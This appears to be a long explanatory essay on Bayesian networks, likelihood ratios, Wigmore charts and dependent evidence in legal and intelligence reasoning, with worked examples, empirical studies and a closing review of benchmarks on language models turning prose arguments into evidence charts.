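With more than a few items, it becomes hard to keep track of which depend on which. A Bayesian network records this in a diagram of variables, called nodes, joined by arrows. An arrow runs from a "parent" node to a "child" node whose probability depends on it directly. Each node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. (These tables grow quickly as parents are added.)

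Mortera and Thompson (2025) explain in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* that a variable depends on its parents (the variables with arrows pointing to it) but not otherwise on earlier variables. Leaving out an arrow is therefore a claim of conditional independence, which someone can dispute. Arrows usually run from a hypothesis to the evidence it would produce, whereas on a Wigmore chart they run from the evidence up to the hypothesis.

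In *An exploratory study of hybrid explanation of Bayesian network derived likelihood ratios*, Keppens uses a small network by Paolo Garbolino and Franco Taroni to test how well a model can explain likelihood ratios. After a violent crime, investigators recover a trace from the victim that matches a suspect. The four nodes are whether the suspect committed the crime, whether he had contact with the victim, whether a trace passed from him to her, and whether the recovered trace matches him. Arrows run from guilt to contact and transfer, from contact to transfer, and from transfer to the match.

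In Keppens's example, the probability of contact is 0.9 if the suspect is guilty and 0.01 if he isn't. Contact leaves a trace with probability 0.9 if he is guilty and 0.2 if he isn't. Without contact nothing transfers. A transferred trace always matches, and if there was no transfer the probability of a match by chance is 0.02. There are then three ways to get a match:

| How the match came about | If guilty | If not guilty |
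|---|---|---|
| Contact and transfer | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 |
| Contact, no transfer, chance match | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0018 | 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.00016 |
| No contact, chance match | 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 | 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198 |
| Total | 0.8138 | 0.02196 |

Dividing 0.8138 by 0.02196 gives a likelihood ratio of about 37. The calculation doesn't require a prior probability of guilt. About nine-tenths of the "not guilty" total comes from chance matches by people who never touched the victim, so a checker can focus on the rate of those matches. If a better test cut it from 2% to 0.2%, the likelihood ratio would rise to about 200.

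### Weak links and shared links

If contact and transfer were certain for a guilty suspect and impossible for an innocent one, the ratio in Keppens's example would be 1 divided by 0.02, or 50. Uncertainty about contact and transfer reduces it to 37. Schum calls reasoning through a chain of uncertain steps "cascaded inference". He and Kadane calculated ratios of this kind for the witnesses against Sacco.

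The factory worker Pelser testified that he saw Sacco at the scene. Let *h* be the probability that Pelser would say so if Sacco was there, and *f* the probability that he would say so if Sacco wasn't. If Sacco was the gunman he was certainly there, so P(there | guilty) is 1 and the likelihood ratio for Pelser's testimony simplifies to:

*h* / [P(there | innocent) × (*h* − *f*) + *f*]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an innocent Sacco would have been at the scene with probability 0.1. Certainty that he was there would then have a ratio of 10 on whether he was guilty. Suppose also that *h* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.2, so that Pelser's testimony has a ratio of 4 on whether Sacco was there. The testimony's ratio on whether Sacco was guilty is 0.8/0.26, or about 3.1, which is lower than either of the other two ratios. Even if only the gunman could have been at the scene, the ratio would be no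 higher than 4, because the testimony can't support Sacco's guilt more strongly than it supports his presence.

Networks prevent double counting by giving evidence items from the same source a shared parent. In the warehouse case, the investigator's report should be the parent of the article and the memo, much as on the redrawn chart. Once the report is known, entering the article and the memo leaves the odds at 1:1. If someone instead draws an arrow from the place of the fire to each document, the software will treat all three as separate observations.

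Sources can also overlap without copying. A second prosecution witness, Wade, would say only that he saw a man who "looked like" Sacco. If Sacco was there, so was a man who looked like him, so Wade's testimony adds something only to the extent that Schum and Kadane doubted Pelser's. Suppose Wade is as reliable as Pelser, and the probability that a lookalike was at the scene if Sacco wasn't is 0.1. Wade's testimony alone then has a ratio of about 2.5, but its ratio is about 1.9 once Pelser's testimony has been counted.

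What a witness already knew can matter just as much. In Mortera and Thompson's example, based on a California case, a man accused of stabbing a drug dealer says he saw "a huge Samoan guy" do it. Blood from the scene has a DNA profile much more common among Samoans than in most other populations. If the man hadn't heard about the DNA, they judge that the probability of his telling this story was 0.05 if he was the killer and 1 if the killer was Samoan, which gives a ratio of 20 in favour of the Samoan. If he had heard about it, they set both probabilities at 1, so the story favours neither account. Someone checking a model's sources should similarly ask what each author had read before writing.

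Treating evidence as independent can also understate its force. The prosecution argued that the fatal bullet came from Sacco's pistol and that Sacco had fired that pistol during the robbery. Each claim makes the other more incriminating. The bullet alone is weaker evidence against Sacco because someone else might have used the gun. Schum calls such evidence synergistic and evidence like Wade's redundant. He distinguishes both from conflicting evidence, such as the testimony of four people across the street that the gunman was not Sacco.

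### Sources that overlap in part

When sources partly share their errors, a simple formula estimates how many independent sources they are worth. Suppose that *k* sources are equally reliable and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. Averaging their estimates reduces the variance of the error (the usual measure of its spread) to [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]/*k* of what a single source would give. The group is therefore worth

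*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

independent sources. Three sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 3/2, or 1.5. If each has a likelihood ratio of 4, their joint ratio would be about 4 to the power 1.5, which is 8. In the warehouse case this would give odds of 2:1, or 67%, between the 50% for pure copying and the 94% for full independence. The last step is exact for agreeing measurements with normally distributed errors, but only a rule of thumb for documents.

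Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources are worth a smaller number of independent ones. If *k* sources are equally correlated, with a positive correlation ρ, they can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent sources, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) sets out. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models used to grade text had an average correlation of 0.391. The formula for equally correlated sources gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6.

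Estimating ρ requires a record of when the sources were right and wrong on many questions. Someone who uses a panel of models every day can build such a record. Three documents about one fire don't come with one, and finding out who copied whom is more useful than guessing a correlation.

### Tribe's case against mathematics at trial

Tribe wrote in reply to the lawyer Michael Finkelstein and the statistician William Fairley, who wanted experts to show juries how Bayes' rule applied to a case. In their example, someone has stabbed a woman, and a palm print on the knife resembles her boyfriend's. Such prints occur in one person in a thousand. They calculated that a juror who had thought it 25% likely that he used the knife should raise that probability to 99.7%.

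But a killer might wear gloves or wipe the knife, and someone might have framed the boyfriend. When Tribe gives each possibility a probability of 10%, the result falls from 99.7% to about 75%. Nobody can measure the chance of a frame-up, so a jury is likely to remember the impressive number and forget the frame-up. Tribe calls this the dwarfing of soft variables. Mathematics may also draw attention to who held the knife and away from intent, which is harder to quantify.

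Tribe's other objections concern the values a criminal trial expresses. He argues that jurors can hardly presume innocence if they must name a probability of guilt at the start, and that a jury that convicts at 95% openly accepts a 5% risk of punishing an innocent person. These are serious objections in criminal courts, but they don't apply to someone checking a model's account of a warehouse fire. His objection about the dwarfing of soft variables does apply, because a model can easily produce a precise figure that omits whatever was hard to estimate.

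Saks and Kidd reply that critics of the calculations forget to ask "compared to what?" Jurors who get no help with the mathematics must still combine the evidence, and people who rely on intuition make predictable errors. In the cab example, they typically answer 80% instead of 41%. Saks and Kidd would let experts present their calculations and leave opposing lawyers to expose what they omit. Tribe's treatment of the palm print partly supports them, because he uses Bayes' rule to show how much the omissions matter. Tribe accepts this use of mathematics and objects only to its formal use at trial.

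### Several claims at once

Another objection is the conjunction problem. Suppose a claimant must prove that a company was careless and that the carelessness caused her injury, each to the civil standard of "more likely than not". If each claim has a probability of 70%, she meets the standard on both. But if the claims are independent, the probability that both are true is 49%, so her case as a whole is slightly more likely to be false than true.

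One reply is that such claims are seldom independent. The probability of A and B together is P(A) × P(B | A), so if the carelessness, once established, makes causation 90% probable, the probability of both is 63%. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a case with enough parts can still fail. In Saks and Kidd's example, the probability of drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, replacing it each time, is only 48%. Likewise, if a checker approves seven independent steps of a model's argument, each 90% likely to be correct, the argument more likely than not contains a mistake.

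The American legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo instead argue, in their theory of relative plausibility, that jurors compare whole explanations and don't assign a probability to each element. In a civil case, the more plausible explanation wins. A criminal conviction requires a plausible explanation of guilt and no plausible explanation of innocence. This makes the conjunction problem much less serious, because the defendant's explanation also has several parts that must all be true. The theory's weakness is that the better of two explanations may still be poor, like the candle story about the warehouse.

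Probabilities can also be used to compare explanations. Neil, Fenton and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging*, point out that it is often difficult to combine both sides' stories in one network, because the sides may disagree about what causes what. They give each side its own network and weight it by how probable it makes the facts, including facts that emerge during the trial. This method keeps Allen and Pardo's focus on whole stories, but someone still has to supply the probabilities.

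### Where the numbers come from

There are no statistics for most of the probabilities in Sacco's case, because nobody can rerun the day of the robbery to count how often he would have been there. Schum argues that ancillary evidence, such as the testimony that Pelser was under a workbench, gives a reasonable basis for judging these probabilities. The judgement is still personal. Bozza and colleagues report that the legal philosopher Anne Ruth Mackor raises this difficulty about prior odds, for which criminal courts seldom have reliable statistics.

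Bozza and colleagues reply that a probability always expresses someone's state of knowledge. Someone who gives a hypothesis a probability of 10% considers it as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn with 10 red balls and 90 white ones, and writing the number down lets others challenge it. Even using a frequency from a DNA database requires judgement, because someone has to decide whether the people in the database are like the suspect in relevant ways.

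To avoid false precision, the Forensic Science Regulator ties the form of the likelihood ratio to the quality of the data. Experts with a large, relevant data set report a figure, rounded to two significant digits if it is 10 or more. Those with limited data give a range, such as "between ten and one hundred times more probable". Those relying on experience alone describe the strength of the evidence in words and state that other experts may differ.

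Bozza and colleagues also recommend sensitivity analysis, which means changing the uncertain numbers to see whether the conclusion changes. They note that very strong evidence, such as DNA in a paternity case, can "wash out" the prior. In the warehouse case, the report's ratio of 4 is too weak to do that, so the prior matters. With the report counted once and the log included, prior odds of 1:1 make the probability of a faulty charger 29%, and prior odds of 1:20 make it 2%. If the log's clock is doubtful and its ratio is only 1/2, the original prior odds of 1:4 give 33%. Prior odds of 1:1 with that weaker log give 67%, which is still too low to state flatly that a faulty charger caused the fire.

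## How well have these methods worked for judges, experts and analysts?

Evidence charts and likelihood ratios are only useful if people can work with them. These methods might make someone's reasoning clearer to others, lead different users to the same assessment, or help people reach correct conclusions more often. One kind of success doesn't guarantee another, since a clearly argued conclusion can be false and a panel can agree on a mistake.

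### Overlapping and contradictory witnesses

The best evidence that people double count comes from an experiment by Schum and Martin (1982), reported in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*. Twenty students at Rice University, none of whom had taken a college course in probability, read testimony from 12 invented criminal cases. Over five and a half weeks, they judged in three ways how strongly the same evidence pointed to guilt or innocence.

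For a whole-case judgement, the students gave one likelihood ratio for everything in the case. For witness-by-witness judgements, they gave a ratio for each main witness, and the researchers multiplied these together. For detailed judgements, they estimated the probability of every step. If a witness put the defendant at the scene, for example, they estimated the probability that a guilty defendant would be there, and the probability that the witness would say so if the defendant wasn't there. Each student made 332 of these estimates, and the researchers combined them with formulas like the one for Pelser's testimony against Sacco.

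The witness-by-witness judgements revealed double counting, which a single number for a whole case couldn't have shown. In four pairs of testimonies, two witnesses who seemed about equally credible reported the same event. Schum and Martin measured how the weight students gave the second witness rose with the weight they gave the first. The four slopes ran from 0.84 to 1.16, where 1 means equal weight. The students double counted even though the instructions asked them to recall the earlier testimony when the two were linked. When the researchers calculated the weights from the detailed estimates, the slopes fell to between 0.17 and 0.66. They found much the same when witnesses reported different events that overlapped, such as one seeing the defendant at the scene and another finding his coat there.

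Giving two witnesses equal weight is a mistake even if they have never spoken to each other, as with Pelser and Wade, the two witnesses against Sacco. On the same invented numbers, a second witness as reliable as Pelser who also put Sacco at the scene would bring the joint ratio on guilt to 6.4. Giving both witnesses Pelser's full 3.1 would bring it to about 9.5.

The students handled contradictions no better. In six pairs, the second witness denied what the first had said. In 57 of the 120 judgements of these pairs, the student either gave the second witness no weight or counted the denial as support for the first, although the same student's detailed estimates implied the opposite. Schum and Martin suggest that early evidence inclines people toward one conclusion, and that they then resist changing their minds.

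A formula corrected these errors by combining probabilities that the students supplied. Schum and Martin point out that the result still depended on those probabilities, so the students did in some sense know that the testimony overlapped. They didn't use this knowledge when asked for a single number per witness. Someone checking a model's answer might therefore do better to ask "if the first report is right, how likely was the second anyway?" than "how much weight does the second report deserve?"

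The experiment tested whether each student's judgements were consistent with one another. It couldn't test their accuracy, because the cases were invented and had no correct ratios. The researchers would leave it to the opposing lawyer to point out overlaps and contradictions, rather than ask jurors to make hundreds of estimates. They argue that attentive people can allow for these problems once someone points them out.

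### Charts and working judges

Wigmore wanted judges and lawyers to use his charts, but there is no sign that any judge ever relied on them. William Twining, who later helped simplify the method, called it a "lead balloon" in 1985. Leclerc and colleagues explain that few evidence scholars had taken it up, and that universities had barely taught it even in Wigmore's lifetime. Nearly everyone who has written about the method has complained that it is complicated and slow. But Twining thought that computers might one day rescue it.

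Leclerc and colleagues wanted to know whether a simpler version would suit working judges. Between 2018 and 2020 they developed one with France's national school for judges and prosecutors, and taught it to 15 magistrates from the Lyon and Grenoble appeal courts. The magistrates worked from two complete case files, whereas earlier writers had mostly charted cases from published judgments, in which a judge has already selected the evidence.

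In one case, a man whom the researchers call Lambert was accused of stabbing a neighbour. The victim, who had taken heroin, named him as the attacker, but nobody else had seen the attack and there was no known motive. A criminal court convicted Lambert and an appeal court acquitted him. Two-thirds of the magistrates thought him guilty. In the other case, a hotel chambermaid called Caro was accused of stealing a watch worth €30,000, which the police never found.

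The user first lists every fact in the file with the evidence for it, then groups these under five to ten "decisive facts", and finally draws a chart with marks for how firmly she believes each one. The researchers noticed that without the chart, the magistrates collected points for the prosecution and points for the defence, and that drawing it made them connect the items to one another.

In the Caro case, the chambermaid said that she had gone back into the room to close a window, which investigators thought would take 25 seconds. According to a police summary of the corridor video, she was in the room for two minutes. But a detailed log of the same video, also in the file, put it at 18 seconds, which made her explanation plausible. The chart compared the summary with the log and showed that the log was the better evidence.

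Charting also exposed assumptions. Caro's phone held almost no text messages, and the police concluded that she had deleted them to hide her guilt. This conclusion relies on the generalisations that a 19-year-old's phone normally contains many messages and that a suspect who deletes them is hiding something. The researchers also found that a finished chart made the judgment easier to write, especially an acquittal for lack of evidence, because the judge could point to the exact step where the proof was insufficient.

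Leclerc and colleagues concluded that routine use was impractical. Even simple cases produced lists of more than 100 items, because investigators now routinely collect phone records, video and DNA. In one year, French judges received about 607,000 criminal cases that had no negotiated settlement, and their superiors assess them partly on how fast they work.

They also found problems that more time wouldn't solve. The police never found the knife used in the stabbing. A neighbour had seen someone leave the building and get into a green car, and the police hadn't followed this up. Some of the magistrates thought these gaps should count in Lambert's favour, and the appeal court also criticised the failure to investigate another person's presence. But the method required evidence beneath every fact, so the chart couldn't show work that the police hadn't done. This is a serious omission. Schum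 and Martin's calculations show that a failure to produce evidence can be at least as informative as testimony on the same point.

Some magistrates thought the researchers' chart of the Lambert case was biased. It had six decisive facts for the prosecution and three for the defence, two of them marked as doubtful. One of the six was that Lambert "may have been present". A judge objected that either he was present or he wasn't, and that if nobody could prove it, he should have the benefit of the doubt. The researchers replied that if they had written "he was present", the objection would have been that nobody knew this. They accepted that no neutral wording was available and that the choice of decisive facts influences the conclusion.

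The study's evidence that charts make reasoning clearer is mostly the opinions of the researchers and 15 magistrates, gathered in discussions and questionnaires. It had no comparison group. It also can't show whether charts lead to better verdicts, because nobody knows for certain who stabbed the neighbour or took the watch in the cases it used.

### Whether users agree

Two competent people who use a chart to test the same argument should get similar results. The Kercher study gives reason to doubt that they will. All three teams started from the same 49 propositions about the knife from Sollecito's flat, but they didn't settle on the same question. The team drawing the Wigmore chart asked whether the knife was consistent with the wounds, while the team building the Bayesian network asked whether someone had used it to stab Kercher.

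Dawid and colleagues also left most of the probabilities in their network blank because they couldn't find values they could defend. The network therefore never produced a probability that this was the knife. It still showed what such a calculation would assume. For example, it had no arrows between several experts' opinions on whether a single knife had made both wounds, so it assumed that those opinions didn't influence each other. That would be wrong if the experts had discussed the case.

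Dawid and colleagues concluded that Wigmore charts suit lawyers, Bayesian networks suit forensic scientists, and chain event graphs suit the police. This is a reasonable guess based on what each diagram contains, but they didn't test the diagrams on any of these groups.

Leya Hampson and Ludi van Leeuwen have compared networks of a whole case that two people built independently. *AI for Evidential Reasoning*, van Leeuwen, Scheffers and Verheij's summary of a December 2025 workshop, reports that the two people differed in how they went from the diagram to the numbers. At the same workshop, Marouschka Vink of the Netherlands Forensic Institute presented template networks that experts can reuse to keep their work consistent across cases. Templates are promising for findings that recur, such as a matching trace, but harder to imagine for a dispute about who drove away in a green car.

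Schum and Martin's students agreed more when the researchers broke the task down. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), their agreement on which cases had the strongest evidence was 0.17 for whole-case judgements, 0.54 for witness-by-witness judgements and 0.29 for detailed ones. However, the researchers had already worked out the structure of every argument and the students only supplied numbers, whereas people in the Kercher study had to decide on the structure themselves.

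The students also agreed most about whole cases when they judged witness by witness, which is when they double counted. A group can agree because its members all make the same mistake. If several checkers approve a model's answer, they may all have missed that some of its evidence comes from the same source.

### Bayes' rule in the English courts

English appeal judges have been hostile to Bayes' rule as a tool for juries. In *R v Adams*, the prosecution's case rested on a DNA match that it said would occur by chance in one person in 200 million. But the rape victim hadn't picked Denis Adams out of an identity parade and said he didn't look like her attacker, and his girlfriend gave him an alibi. A defence statistician explained to the jurors how to put a number on each of these points and combine them with the DNA evidence.

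The jury convicted Adams. In 1996 the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial because the judge hadn't told jurors how to weigh the evidence if they preferred not to use Bayes' rule. It also said the rule would plunge a jury into "inappropriate and unnecessary realms of theory and complexity". The defence used the rule again at the retrial, and the second jury also convicted. When Adams appealed again, the court said juries in similar cases should not hear such evidence.

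In *R v T* (2010), a footwear examiner used likelihood ratios to compare marks at a murder scene with the defendant's trainers. He multiplied ratios of 5 for the sole pattern, 10 for the size and 2 for the wear to get 100, and reported "moderate" support without disclosing the calculation. The figure for the pattern depended on which shoes he counted, because that sole was common among shoes police sent to laboratories but much rarer among all shoes sold. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction and held that footwear data weren't reliable enough for this kind of calculation, but it didn't extend the objection to DNA.

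The objection in *Adams*, like most of Tribe's, is about jurors and hardly affects someone checking a model's answer. The one in *R v T* applies to any checker, because a likelihood ratio is only as reliable as the data behind it and readers can't question a calculation they haven't seen. Forensic scientists kept using likelihood ratios afterwards, as the Forensic Science Regulator's current guidance shows. Neither court had evidence about whether jurors who use Bayes' rule reach more accurate verdicts.

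### Problems with known answers

Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, tested a system for intelligence analysts on three problems with correct answers, so that they could measure accuracy. The system, BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi), helps a small group build a Bayesian network and write a report from it. It borrows from the Delphi method, in which people give their views anonymously, see what the others think and revise their own, with the help of a facilitator.

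The researchers randomly assigned 256 people either to one of 25 teams using BARD or to a comparison group of 58 who worked alone with ordinary office software. The BARD users had about two hours of initial training. The comparison group received general advice on reasoning and lessons in working out probabilities on paper. Markers gave points for correct answers and for specific observations that a good justification should include, such as one source being more reliable than another.

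| Problem | Individuals (mean points) | BARD teams (mean points) | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and Cancer | 3.5 | 7.4 | 13 |
| Kernel Error, part 1 | 4.1 | 8.4 | 18 |
| Kernel Error, part 2 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 16 |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 22 |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 16 |

On each problem, the teams' average lead was 1.4 to 2.2 times the standard deviation of the individuals' scores, a very large effect. The markers could often tell which reports came from BARD because it used a template, but the researchers disguised 30 reports as coming from the other group and found no effect on the marks.

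The second part of Kernel Error tests "explaining away". If a lawn is wet and either rain or a sprinkler could be the cause, learning that it rained should make the sprinkler a less likely cause. The teams' lead grew on this part. The second part of Cyberattack tests dependent evidence, where two sources may share the same errors, so it comes closest to testing for double counting. The teams' lead did not grow there, and they earned only about a third of the points. Some of the missing points were for observations that people may have understood but not written down.

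Teams and individuals differed in more than their software, since a team can divide up the work and submit its best member's report. An earlier experiment, *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, avoided this problem by giving BARD to people working alone. According to Korb and colleagues, the BARD users earned 48% of the points and the comparison group earned 32%, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. Building the network therefore seems to help even when people work alone.

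About half the participants in the team experiment dropped out before the end, though most of the teams kept going. The US intelligence research agency that funded BARD had planned a larger independent test of four such systems, but the test ended early because too many volunteers left. A bigger limitation is that the problems supplied all the probabilities. The experiments therefore show that ordinary people can combine given numbers more accurately with a network than without one, but not that they can find good numbers, which is where Dawid and colleagues got stuck.

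I know of no comparable result for Wigmore charts, but there is some evidence about a relative.

In argument mapping, students use software to draw a tree of the claims in an argument and what supports them. Korb and colleagues cite a review by Alvarez Ortiz, which found that a one-semester course in argument mapping raised critical-thinking scores by at best about 0.6 standard deviations compared with other courses. This is weak evidence that mapping a particular case leads to the right answer, because it measures general skill after months of practice.

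### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have promoted a simpler method for decades. Richards Heuer of the CIA designed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to stop analysts from favouring evidence that fits what they already believe. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and marks whether each piece is consistent with each hypothesis. She adds up only the inconsistencies and treats the hypothesis with the fewest as the most likely.

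The table does make her compare contrary evidence with every hypothesis. But the scores don't distinguish evidence that a hypothesis strongly predicts from evidence that it merely allows, a difference that a likelihood ratio measures. The scoring also counts a report again for every document that repeats it, because each document gets its own row.

*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom learned ACH and had to use it. All 50 then estimated the probability that a man belonged to each of four fictional tribes, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him. The ACH group was marginally less accurate than the other group. Its probabilities were also less coherent, meaning that they followed basic rules, such as adding up to 100%, less closely.

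Dhami and colleagues (2019) looked at how the same analysts had worked. Four-fifths of those without ACH training drew up a similar table anyway, and most of those with the training ignored the instruction to count only inconsistencies. The two groups in the trial therefore behaved more alike than intended. The task also didn't favour ACH, which departs from Bayes' rule when some hypotheses start out much more probable than others, as they did here.

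Karvetski and Mandel tried a task closer to real intelligence work, with sources of varying reliability, and again ACH did not improve coherence. They also cite an experiment by Whitesmith in which ACH did not reduce confirmation bias. When psychologists gave 191 law students a case against a suspect, those trained in ACH and those only told about bias were equally willing to look for evidence that might clear him. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the table.

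The bias may also be less common among professionals than Heuer feared. In a test of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets without special instruction in ACH, about two-thirds weighed the evidence on both sides, and about a fifth relied only on evidence that fitted a hypothesis. But the participants received all the evidence in a table, so the test couldn't show whether they would have looked for contrary evidence themselves.

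The experiments therefore support one narrow claim about accuracy, which is that a Bayesian network helps people combine probabilities they already have. None of them shows that any of these methods makes real verdicts more accurate. This would be hard to test because courts rarely learn from another source whether a verdict was correct.

### Judging evidence as a story

Some critics think the whole approach is mistaken because people don't judge evidence piece by piece. In experiments in the 1980s, the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie found that people acting as jurors build a story from the evidence, fill its gaps with what they know about the world, and choose the verdict that fits it best. On this view, the weight of an item depends on the other evidence. For example, a revolver beside a body means more once a neighbour reports hearing a shot from the same flat.

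Schum and Martin's results give this objection some support. They included six pairs of testimonies in which the first was meant to give the second more weight, like the revolver and the shot. The students gave both testimonies about the same weight, and breaking the task down made no difference. Schum and Martin attributed this to how they had written the evidence, but the method still didn't reveal the connection as it had revealed overlaps. A Bayesian network can represent evidence that reinforces other evidence if whoever builds it has noticed the connection.

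People think in stories, but not necessarily well. In one of Pennington and Hastie's experiments, everyone received the same evidence about a killing. When the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events and the defence's came witness by witness, 78% voted to convict. When the researchers swapped the two arrangements, 31% did. The order of presentation changed the verdicts, which is a good reason to check a story by some other means. Schum and Martin's students also agreed least on their judgements of the whole case.

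Stories still help people find what is missing. The magistrates who doubted Lambert's guilt wanted to know about the person in the green car, and the chart had no place for that question. A checker could start with rival stories, using the method of Bex and his colleagues. A model's account of a fire or a theft may read well for the same reason a well-ordered prosecution case does, so the checker should examine its parts before deciding whether to believe it.

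## Can an AI system turn a written argument into a chart or a network?

Evidence charts, argument graphs and Bayesian networks all consist of separate propositions with links between them, but a model's answer is usually prose. Someone has to convert it before they can look for unanswered objections, compute which arguments survive or multiply likelihood ratios. This is slow work for people, and the French magistrates who tried charting had to list more than 100 items even in simple cases. A model that could do it in minutes would remove the main practical objection to charts, provided its chart matched the original argument.

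Carneiro, Meirelles and colleagues (2026) point out in *CHARLIE* that formal models of evidence typically assume someone has already done this preparation. Their system does part of it for a police forensic institute in Brazil. It answers the same questions about every document, such as where a crash happened and how badly people were hurt, and stores the answers in a table with links to the sources. The institute has used it on a year's worth of traffic accident reports, about 2,000 documents. Charting an argument is harder than filling in such a table, because a report gives the location of a crash but may not spell out which facts are reasons to believe others.

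### How a conversion can go wrong

Suppose the model's answer about the warehouse reads: "The investigator, the insurer and the local paper all report that the fire began at the charging bench. A faulty charger was therefore to blame." A converter that copies out the two sentences and draws an arrow between them omits the unstated premise that fires at charging benches are nearly always caused by faulty chargers. A converter might also invent a link by showing the investigator's report as support for "a charger had a fault", although the report gives no cause.

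The converter can also interpret the argument too charitably. It might add that the investigator ruled out every other source of heat at the bench, because a sensible person arguing this way would have checked. The added premise makes the step look reasonable, so the checker approves an argument that isn't in the model's text.

Writing out an argument's unstated generalisation is how a chart exposes a gap, so added premises have to be allowed, but the chart should mark them as additions. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. The system breaks documents into Toulmin's parts and records whether each part came from a document or was added later. Nobody can alter the extracted parts during the analysis, so a correction doesn't erase the original reading. The model can propose changes to the working argument, but only a person can accept them. Four professionals,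 from consulting, product development, law and immunology, tried the system. They wanted to separate the role evidence plays in an argument from its credibility, which depended on things like its source and age.

A small conversion error can reverse a formal result. In the warehouse graph with three arguments, the power log (B) attacked the model's conclusion (A) and a maintenance note (C) attacked the log, so the conclusion survived. If the converter omits the second attack, the grounded extension changes from {A, C} to {B, C} and the conclusion is rejected, even though the computation is correct for each graph.

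### Extracting the reasoning in scientific papers

*ARCHE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on the introductions of 70 scientific papers, half from biology and half from the physical sciences. Each model received an introduction and a list of claims taken from it and from the abstracts of the works it cited, and had to draw a tree of reasoning that led to the paper's core idea.

Every step in the tree had to take one of three standard forms. A deduction combines a general rule with a case that falls under it. An induction combines particular observations with a pattern they share. An abduction combines a puzzling observation with existing knowledge that would explain it. The models could add premises that the scientists had left unstated. A program then looked for structural defects, such as loops and disconnected claims, and sent defective trees back to the model for repair.

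Li and colleagues used two measures. The first, reasoning edge accuracy, is the percentage of steps in which the conclusion follows from the premises. Three models voted on each step, except that steps mixing incompatible forms counted as wrong without a vote. The models' verdicts matched human judgements more than 88% of the time. The second measure, entity coverage, is the percentage of the paper's key concepts, usually eight to ten, that appear in the correct steps.

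| Model | Reasoning edge accuracy | Entity coverage | Steps per tree | Valid steps per tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 41.4% | 54.1% | 13.2 | 5.3 |
| o3 | 35.6% | 60.5% | 11.7 | 4.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 24.2% | 69.7% | 11.0 | 3.3 |
| Grok 4 | 22.2% | 61.7% | 20.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o | 15.8% | 24.3% | 9.2 | 1.2 |

Of the ten models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy and Claude Opus 4 had the highest coverage. None extracted a complete chain in standard form. Grok 4 produced the longest trees, but they contained no more valid steps than o3's, which were just over half as long.

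Much of the failure came from errors in notation. When Li and colleagues counted only correctly formatted steps, GPT-4o got 63% of its deductions right, and Grok 3 got between 74% and 87% of its steps right, depending on the form. They conclude that the models don't grasp the forms of reasoning. But the models may simply have had trouble with an unfamiliar labelling scheme, in which case a checker using plainer notation would get better charts. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so it's unknown how well their successors would do.

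The accuracy measure has a flaw that a better model wouldn't fix. It counts a step as correct if the conclusion follows from the premises, whether or not the scientists reasoned that way. A model can therefore score higher by inventing a premise to fill a gap in the paper than by recording the gap. This is the wrong incentive for checking arguments, because an accurate chart of a bad argument must include its bad steps.

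### Charting court cases

*A Law Reasoning Benchmark for LLM with Tree-Organized Structures* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a test of Wigmore charting. It adapts the simplified charts of Anderson, Schum and Twining and applies them to 453 Chinese court cases. From the description of a case, a model has to identify the facts that need proving, attach the evidence for each one, and state the generalisation (called an "experience") that justifies each link.

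They illustrate the idea with the English case of Edith Thompson, whose lover Freddie Bywaters killed her husband. The evidence is that she had written to Bywaters and gone out with him behind her husband's back, and the conclusion is that she incited him to murder. One of the generalisations on the chart is that "older women tend to dominate". Few readers would accept the step from evidence to conclusion after seeing that written out.

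The models did badly at attaching evidence to facts. The best system was an agent built on GPT-4o mini, with tools for looking up legal knowledge and reviewing its own work. It found 41% of the evidence in the reference charts, but only about 10% of what it attached was correct. On the usual score combining these two measures, it got 16.5 out of 100, and GPT-4o without the tools got 13.1. Shen and colleagues found that models tended to attach evidence to a fact whether or not any real inference connected them. This would defeat one of the simplest checks on a chart, looking for claims with no evidence beneath them, because unsupported claims would have evidence attached too.

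These models are old too. A model drafted the reference charts and paid workers corrected them, so the charts may still reflect some of the model's tendencies. Shen and colleagues scored each generalisation by how many words it shared with the reference, which can't distinguish a true generalisation from a false one in similar words.

People who work with a model run into related problems. Scheffers, in *Creating an argumentation-based system for fraud detection in law enforcement*, asked five researchers in AI and law to write rules for recognising online fraud in complaints like those the Dutch police receive. Two of them could use ChatGPT. The rules it produced from the legal definition of fraud were too general to apply to the complaints, and the rules it produced from example complaints fitted little beyond those examples. The two researchers dropped its rules and started again from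 the statute, though they felt that trying ChatGPT first had helped them learn the task quickly.

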